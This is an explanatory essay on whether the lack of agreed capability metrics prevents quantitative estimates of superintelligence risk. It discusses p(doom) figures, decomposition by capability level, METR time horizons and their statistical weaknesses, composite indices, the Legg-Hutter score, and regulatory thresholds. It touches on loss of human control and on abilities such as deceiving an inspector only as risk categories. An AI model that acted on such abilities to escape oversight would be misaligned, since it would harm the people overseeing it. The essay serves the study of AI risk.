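# Whether Unknown Capability Metrics Prevent Quantitative Estimates of Superintelligence Risk

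## What would an estimate of superintelligence risk have to contain?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how soon one might be built and whether people could keep control of it, and some of them estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, including human extinction. That probability depends on how able future AI systems will be, and researchers have no agreed unit for measuring that ability, so some people conclude that the probability can't be calculated.

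Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The same week, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that the institute's panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

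Part of the gap comes from the wording. Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone by about 2036, while the panel's is for the death of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. Hubinger's longer period raises the probability, but the worse outcome lowers it. The panel also gave a figure of 2% for its outcome by 2050, which allows a fairer comparison. Hubinger puts extinction by 2036 above 10%, which implies a probability above 10% for the panel's outcome by 2050, at least five times the panel's estimate. That is still a large disagreement, but much smaller than the factor of about thirty in the headlines.

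### Which system, and what harm?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. A company or the scientific community does not qualify because it does worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

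Bostrom's phrases "much smarter" and "practically every field" are imprecise. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) specify the tasks and the humans to compare against, and they set a higher bar by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough test, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The AI has to beat that group reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited tools could always build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. Because the bar is higher, a forecaster whose beliefs stay the same should give superintelligence by 2035 a lower probability under this definition than under Bostrom's.

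Risk has a more settled meaning. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) treats a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in a text on risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes quantitative analysis from assessments that end in an adjective such as "small". A quantitative analyst computes the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios to produce a probability distribution over outcomes. Multiplying probability by severity is simpler but loses information. A one-in-a-thousand chance that 8 billion people die and the certain death of 8 million people both come to 8 million expected deaths, but few governments would treat them alike.

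People discussing AI risk often confuse levels of severity. Extinction means that every human dies. In the forecasting studies, catastrophe usually means that at least 10% of humanity dies, which is now more than 800 million people, but the survivors could rebuild. The popular term p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, does not distinguish between the two. Some people who use it mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

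People can change what a risk estimate means when they repeat it. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). He gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Axios quotes no death toll or date from him. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute cited the remark as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

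The threshold for "catastrophe" matters just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The same panel's 2% estimate was for the death of a tenth of humanity by that year. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to do catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Those judgments are consistent with an estimate of 0.3% for the death of 800 million people.

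### The estimate as a sum over levels of ability

Hubinger later added that the risk from today's models remains low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported. The figure of more than 10% therefore rests on systems that do not exist yet, and a forecaster who wants to show how it comes about has to state how able those systems will be. One way is to sort the possible futures by the highest level of ability that any AI system reaches before a chosen date:

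$$P(K) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,P(K \mid c)$$

Here $K$ is the bad outcome, say a catastrophe by 2050, and $c$ is a level of ability. $P(c)$ is the probability that $c$ is the highest level reached by then, and $P(K \mid c)$ is the probability of the catastrophe if it is. Only the highest level counts because a world with superintelligence has also passed through the lower levels and would otherwise be counted several times.

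Some invented numbers show how the sum behaves.

| Highest level by 2050 | Chance of ending there | Chance of catastrophe there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| About today's level | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Human level | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Superintelligence | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.35% |

More than nine tenths of the total comes from the bottom row, which is also the row people know least about. If the danger there is 40% instead of 20%, the total rises to 8.35%. Estimating the other two rows more carefully would change the total very little.

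The Forecasting Research Institute has had its panel fill in part of such a table. For an AI catastrophe by 2030 the median expert gave 0.08% in a world of slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant, and 1% in a world of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If those were the only two worlds, the panel's overall 0.3% would imply a chance of about 24% for the rapid one. (This is a rough back-calculation. There are worlds in between, and medians taken question by question need not add up.)

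The formula is a theorem of probability, so everyone in the dispute can accept it. But using it requires a scale for $c$, a forecast of $c$ and the danger at each $c$, and all three are unknown.

An estimate needs a scale for capability. The panel used verbal descriptions, and two experts can interpret "matches or surpasses the best humans" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, where $c$ is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. In September 2026 these models forecast a top score of 176 six months later. When each assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The index is a more definite scale, but it helps only to the extent that it tracks the abilities that would matter in a catastrophe. Genewein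 and colleagues use a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. It places every possible system on one continuum, but nobody can compute it.

Ability may not fit on a single scale. CBS News quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that as AI surpasses humans "on more and more axes" it becomes harder to understand exactly how capable it is. If ability has ten axes with three grades each, the table needs 59,049 rows, one for each combination.

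The estimate would then need a forecast, which Genewein and colleagues split into how much computing power developers will have and what abilities it will produce. They find computing power easier to forecast. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms add a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of a little over 11 times a year, which they round down to 10, or ten billion times over a decade. How much ability would grow as a result is much less clear. It could grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between, and faster still if AI systems speed up AI research.

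The danger at each level also depends on how good the alignment plan is and how fast AI progresses. Hubinger added to his warning that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A good plan would lower $P(K \mid c)$ without changing $c$. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society get less time to adapt. A world that reaches superintelligence in 2028 and one that gets there in 2048 would fall in the same row of the table but could face very different odds. Pachocki expects that an AI can become very dangerous if it surpasses "enough" human abilities, even if it doesn't exceed humans at everything. If so, the rows below superintelligence may need larger numbers than the invented ones above.

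### Chance, ignorance and wrong formulas

A person who says "10%" may be expressing either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. Even someone who knows everything about a fair die has only a one-in-six chance of predicting the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the process, such as not knowing whether a die is loaded. A few hundred rolls would mostly resolve that uncertainty.

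The distinction affects the estimate when the event can repeat. Suppose ten laboratories each build a superintelligence. If each system has an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%. If there is instead a 10% chance that nobody can control any superintelligence, and a 90% chance that all of them are harmless, the risk from ten systems is 10%, the same as from one. Uncertainty about the missing plan for alignment is largely epistemic, since research could in principle show whether a plan exists.

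Epistemic uncertainty can concern the numbers in a formula or the formula itself. Under parameter uncertainty, the formula is right but an input is vague. For example, a driver with 120 kilometres to go who expects to average between 80 and 100 kilometres an hour can expect to arrive in 72 to 90 minutes. Under model uncertainty, the formula may be wrong. If the route turns out to include a ferry that sails twice a day, distance divided by speed is the wrong formula, and a better estimate of the speed would not help.

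Forecasts of AI ability involve a lot of uncertainty about both parameters and models. Changing one parameter, the yearly growth in effective computing power, from tenfold to fivefold makes the total after ten years about a thousand times smaller. Model uncertainty includes whether ability rises linearly or exponentially with computing power, and whether the list of scenarios omits the one that happens. Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition of risk to address this second problem, completeness.

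An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past frequencies. No such record exists for superintelligence, so an estimate of its risk would express a degree of confidence, as when a doctor who has never seen a particular combination of symptoms says that one diagnosis is 70% likely. Such a number is not necessarily worthless, because people can test a forecaster by collecting many predictions made at 10% and checking whether about one in ten came true. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the research programme that the psychologist Philip Tetlock built on such tests, in which researchers define an event, set a deadline and wait. This method cannot test forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added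 that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### What "unknown" might rule out

Scribner writes that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" of AI killing off humanity. That could mean that nobody can give an estimate, that any honest estimate would have a very wide range, or that nobody could check the estimate afterwards. People switch between these claims, but each needs a different argument.

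If nobody can quantify the risk, the published figures are only feelings expressed as numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* comes close to this view when it describes them as vague intuitions behind "a facade of quantification". A natural objection to the figures is that $c$ has no scale, and if "level of ability" has no definite meaning, neither does the probability of reaching it. A defender can reply that $P(K)$ is well defined even if $c$ is not, since "everyone is dead by 2036" can be defined without a benchmark.

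The claim about width is that the terms are meaningful but their values are too uncertain. If the chance of superintelligence by 2050 is anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, their product ranges from 0.01% to 45%, a 4,500-fold spread. That range is still an estimate, and its usefulness depends on the decision. It is enough for a regulator who would act on any risk above 0.001%, because the whole range is above that threshold.

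Whether an estimate can be checked is a separate question from how wide its range is. The AI forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard gave a 0.47% probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2030. If a rival forecast says 10% and no catastrophe occurs, the dashboard will have given that outcome a probability of 99.53% and the rival 90%. The outcome would favour the dashboard by only about 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, which are easier to count, but somebody would have to justify the step from small to large. A perfect scale of AI ability would narrow the range of the estimates but do little to make them checkable, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast.

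## How well can the abilities of AI systems be measured?

Of the three missing inputs, the scale for ability has had the most practical work. The best-known scale measures ability in hours of human labour. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because scores on ordinary benchmarks have no clear real-world meaning. A system that goes from 70% to 85% on a mathematics test has improved, but the two percentages don't show what work it can now take over.

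### How METR arrives at a number

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most of 2026, METR measured time horizons with a suite of 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks range from a second to less than 30 hours of human work. Each has written instructions and an automatic check that marks the result pass or fail.

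METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks while being timed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. When nobody tried a task or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Such estimates cover 29% of the suite, according to the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

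Next the AI system attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for a task and $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the system succeeds. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, with slope $\beta$, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by $2^{\beta}$.

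Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points fix $\beta$ at roughly 0.6, and the curve gives the following chances.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

People often misread time horizons. METR explains on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a horizon of 12 hours does not mean the system works for 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 12-hour horizon also does not mean the system has an even chance of completing each 12-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first suite. It always succeeded on about a third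 of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In METR's first fit, to models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

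### Why the top of the scale is loose

The 12-hour figure came with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported the number in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) but did not take it literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. To estimate the limit of a model's abilities, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that were too hard. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than 8 hours, Cotra counts 14 that Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time and four that it solved reliably.

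With about 20 long tasks, chance alone moves the measured success rate by around 11 percentage points either way (one standard error). The table above shows that ten points, near the middle of the curve, correspond to a doubling or halving of the task length. An error of one standard error therefore shifts the horizon by a factor of about two, and an error twice as large shifts it by a factor of about four. Running the model more often on the same tasks helps little, because the extra attempts mostly repeat the first result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The upper bound of 66 hours depends on the assumed shape of the curve in a region with no data, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

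The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions. The lengths of the rest are estimates. Because estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be those that somebody overestimated, just as the highest scorers on a test have usually had some luck.

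In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite.

A saturated suite can still show that a new model is better than the last one and set a lower bound on its ability. Lee points out that it can't show how much better the model is, so nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real. Using a stricter success rate moves the measurement back to a range with more data. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, and the suite has many tasks around that length that people have timed. But the 80% horizon has its own weakness, which appeared when METR tried other ways of fitting the curve.

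### Testing the measure itself

Alexander Barry published those trials in a note for METR in March 2026, shortly after METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. Most of the reasonable alternatives he tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The easiest tasks in the suite are the main cause of the problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail at trivial ones. Each of these failures counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so the measure needs careful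 interpretation.

Other choices affect the estimates as much. When Barry left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and the difference came almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks, at which this model is very good. Barry also estimated that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. He simulated data with more noise, found that the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to data with no noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 25 to 40%, though he warned against relying on the result. Nearly all these variants stay inside the original confidence interval, which reflects the width of the interval as much as the robustness of the method.

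Other corrections make the horizons longer. METR averages only the human attempts that succeeded, which makes a task look quicker than it is if many people gave up. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people, horizons would be longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

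The doubling time held up much better, moving by less than 10% in every variant of the blogger's analysis. This is because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, and the slope of the line through their logarithms doesn't change. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this. The choice of tasks also matters. After METR enlarged its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%.

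This pattern is a problem for estimating risk because the sum over levels of ability depends on which level a system has reached, and the level is the part that can be off by a factor of two or more.

Nguyen and Fithian tested an assumption behind METR's time horizons, that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for the AI. So a system needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks held back from the fitting, the curve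 predicted successes better than the straight line on all 12 of their scoring measures.

They don't dispute the exponential growth, and the practical damage is limited to models from the era of GPT-4. They worry about new, longer tasks, because there is no reason to expect these to continue the straight part of the line. If there is another flat stretch between, say, two days and two weeks, models will get through it quickly, and the chart will show a sudden leap in ability when the real gain was small. A steep stretch would make real progress look like a stall.

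### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR responded to the saturation of its old task suite with a new one on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on the tasks with clear answers. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

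Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, links this gap to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewarded for what works, needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Programming and mathematics provide one, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was promising, and people may still disagree about the answer.

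Skills are easier to both train and test when answers can be checked. Benchmarks therefore consist mostly of the tasks on which AI improves fastest, and a chart built from them probably overstates progress in general. Progress in judgement seems slower, but there are only a few results so far, there is no agreed unit of measurement, and scoring takes up the time of the few people qualified to do it.

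### Benchmarks and real work

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes the automatic check. Its task lengths are also based on how long the work would take somebody new to the project. A new hire or a freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours, but a colleague who knows the code might need a fraction of that.

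Critics go too far in treating these caveats as fatal. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own points that its tasks, unlike real ones, involve no other agents, few limits on resources, and little penalty for mistakes. It adds that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace most knowledge workers. A biased sample of engineers does distort the hours on the axis, but the reanalyses show that only a special kind of bias would distort the trend.

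Ramez Naam's objection is more troubling because it uses data from inside the companies. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published success rates of AI agents on their own staff's work, sorted by how long the work would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward to account for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam compares these figures with benchmark time horizons that he extrapolates from a composite index of model scores. The benchmark horizons are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

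Part of the apparent contradiction comes from different meanings of a human hour. METR's newcomers may need up to ten times as long as an expert in the field, as Naam acknowledges, and an expert's time is the natural measure inside OpenAI. That would leave a factor of about three or four to explain. The work is also judged differently, since an agent at work has to satisfy a colleague. And the benchmark mostly contains tasks that somebody has shown to be possible, while much of research consists of trying things that turn out not to work.

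The choice of 80% also has a large effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives October success rates of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, so the 50% horizon inside the company was around two hours. That is much longer than 16 minutes, but well short of the 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal index for the best available models.

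Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's figures for harder tasks are evidence against this. In March the success rates for the same two bands were 23% and 13%. On a curve of METR's type, the odds of success are $(h/t)^{\beta}$. The odds for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of nearly 2.9. The drop from one band to the next suggests a $\beta$ of between 0.7 and 1, which means that $h$ grew three- to fivefold in seven months, or doubled every three to five months, about the pace of METR's chart. This estimate uses only two bands and two dates, and the kind of work that researchers hand to agents may have changed in between. But the agents probably got better at hard tasks at roughly the benchmark's speed while staying unreliable on easy ones.

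OpenAI also broke October's results down by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A single time horizon averages over these differences.

It isn't obvious which success rate matters for danger. A company that wants to replace an employee needs a high one, while an attacker who can fail without consequence needs a much lower one. A 5% chance per attempt gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. The attempts probably aren't independent, though. METR's repeated attempts at the same task mostly all succeed or all fail, which suggests that a model either can do a task or can't. If so, repeating it 20 times adds little. A time horizon doesn't show which case applies, and METR and OpenAI have measured time horizons almost entirely on software and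 AI research.

### Combining many tests into one number

No single test covers everything, and each one saturates in its turn. Composite indices get round both problems by joining tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the one most forecasters use, including the AI forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard. It relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. Every system $j$ gets an ability $\alpha_j$ and every test item $i$ a difficulty $\theta_i$. In a basic version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that the system succeeds depends only on the distance between them:

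$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i$$

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. This lets two systems share a scale without having taken the same test. Suppose an old model took tests X and Y, and a new model took Y and Z. Their scores on Y show how far apart the models are, and adjusting for that gap shows how much harder Z is than X. A third model that took only Z can then be compared with a fourth that took only X. As models near the top score on old tests, harder tests extend the scale upwards.

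The scores on such a scale have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and shifting the difficulties to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so a model that scores 176 is not 10% more able than one that scores 160. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can combine many benchmarks because Epoch AI doesn't tie it to an outside quantity such as human time, but this also makes the scores harder to interpret. People interpret them by comparing the index with METR's time horizons. Among the models METR has measured, an increase of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Naam.

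Nguyen and Fithian computed an ability score from METR's data without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the score matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may in effect have been plotting general ability on software tasks, with hours as labels on the axis, which would make the agreement between the scales less surprising than it sounds.

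An index is also biased if the measures it combines are biased. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports signs of faster progress on three metrics, but cautions that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and computers can check the answers. Internal indices have the same limitation. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

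Another problem with using a composite index as the scale for the risk sum is that it averages across skills. In an index of ten equally weighted skills, one of which is breaking into secure computers, a model that gains 30 points on that skill alone raises its overall score by 3 points. A model that gains 3 points on every skill has the same overall increase. The second model may be better for most commercial purposes, but a government would worry more about the first.

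### Does any scale continue past human level?

Task difficulty can be measured in human time only up to a point. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, so a task that would fill one person's whole working life is only about twelve doublings above METR's 16-hour limit. Beyond that, METR would have to count the work of teams, and a job that a hundred people can finish in a year is different from one that takes a single person a century. Superintelligence would begin with tasks that no human or group has managed, but those tasks have no human time, so an AI that does one gets no credit on the scale.

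A test can measure how much a system improves something instead of whether it reaches a pass mark. In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human above it. METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

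This measure gives finer detail than a pass or a fail, but it stops working at the same point as human time. Once an AI is cheaper than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the horizon is infinite, as it would be for a much stronger AI. The underlying result, training time in seconds, would still distinguish the two AIs until they approached the hardware's limit.

Direct competition gives a scale without a human ceiling. Chess players have Elo ratings, which depend only on the results of their games, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Chess programs surpassed the human champions long ago, but they can still be rated by playing each other. The method works wherever systems can compete under fixed rules. But a rating applies to one game and one pool of opponents, and there are no ratings for abilities such as running a laboratory or deceiving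 an inspector.

The group test that Genewein and colleagues propose, in which an AI has to beat tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a problem, comes closer to measuring the abilities people worry about. It would be very expensive to run, because twenty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 400 million hours on one problem. In practice, testers would have to use problems on which large communities have already spent similar effort, and then argue about whether the AI had learnt from their work. Passing the test also wouldn't show by how much a system had outperformed the experts.

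Scales that sort AI systems into levels have the same gap at the top. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform: half for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and everyone for "superhuman". The last level has no upper end, so an AI slightly better than the best human gets the same rating as one that is vastly better. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Przemyslaw Chojecki, 2025) scores a system on ten axes, including planning, memory and economic throughput, and combines them in a weighted geometric mean, which penalizes weak spots. With equal weights, nine axes at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give about 0.72, against 0.82 for an ordinary average. The penalty makes sense for someone who wants a fully general worker, but it may understate danger if Pachocki is right that surpassing humans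 on enough axes can suffice.

Only the Legg-Hutter score comes with a definition that covers every possible system. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent $\pi$ acts in an environment $\mu$, which sends it observations and rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within that range. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. The formula doesn't include human performance, so the scale doesn't stop at human level.

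No program can compute $K$ for every input, and because the obstacle is logical, faster computers won't remove it. Suppose such a program existed. You could then write a second program that goes through all possible descriptions in order and prints the first one whose $K$ is above a million bits. The second program might be a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that description. So the first program can't exist.

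Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score for simple agents in 2011 by generating random short programs, using them as environments and averaging the rewards. Sampling doesn't remove the score's heavy dependence on the choice of programming language, which determines how long each program is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, proves that the ranking of agents is entirely subjective in this sense, because a suitably chosen language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score.

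Even with an agreed language and unlimited computing power, the score would be a poor guide to danger, because it gives very little weight to complex environments. An environment that resembles a real company, power grid or virus laboratory takes an enormous number of bits to describe, and each additional bit halves its weight. One that needs 1,000 bits more than a simple puzzle gets $2^{1000}$ times less weight. If two agents differed only in that one could take over a power grid, their scores would agree to hundreds of decimal places.

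## At what level of ability does the danger begin?

Even with a perfect scale of ability, we would still need to know how dangerous each level is, which is the term $P(K \mid c)$ in the sum over levels. Companies and legislators have mostly reduced this question to a single threshold above which a system needs special precautions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without help. A risk threshold is an amount of expected harm or a probability of harm, such as, to invent an example, a one-in-100,000 chance per year that a model helps somebody kill a thousand people.

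The difference between capability thresholds and risk thresholds matters when a company decides who may use a model. A model is equally capable whether it is limited to twenty vetted employees or sold to the public, but far fewer people can misuse it in the first case. Its risk may therefore be acceptable in one setting and not the other, even though it is on the same side of a capability threshold in both. Capability thresholds are popular because testers can, at least in principle, check them by giving the system a task, whereas applying a risk threshold requires an estimate of the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that developers decide how much risk is acceptable and then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level.

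### Where companies and legislators draw the line

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they watch for in their models and how they will respond to them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three. For hacking, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Google DeepMind's when it can help enough with serious attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on the resulting harm, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no threshold for hacking.

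Legislators wanted a quantity that a company can calculate without testing anything, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number in SB 53, a law in force since January 2026.

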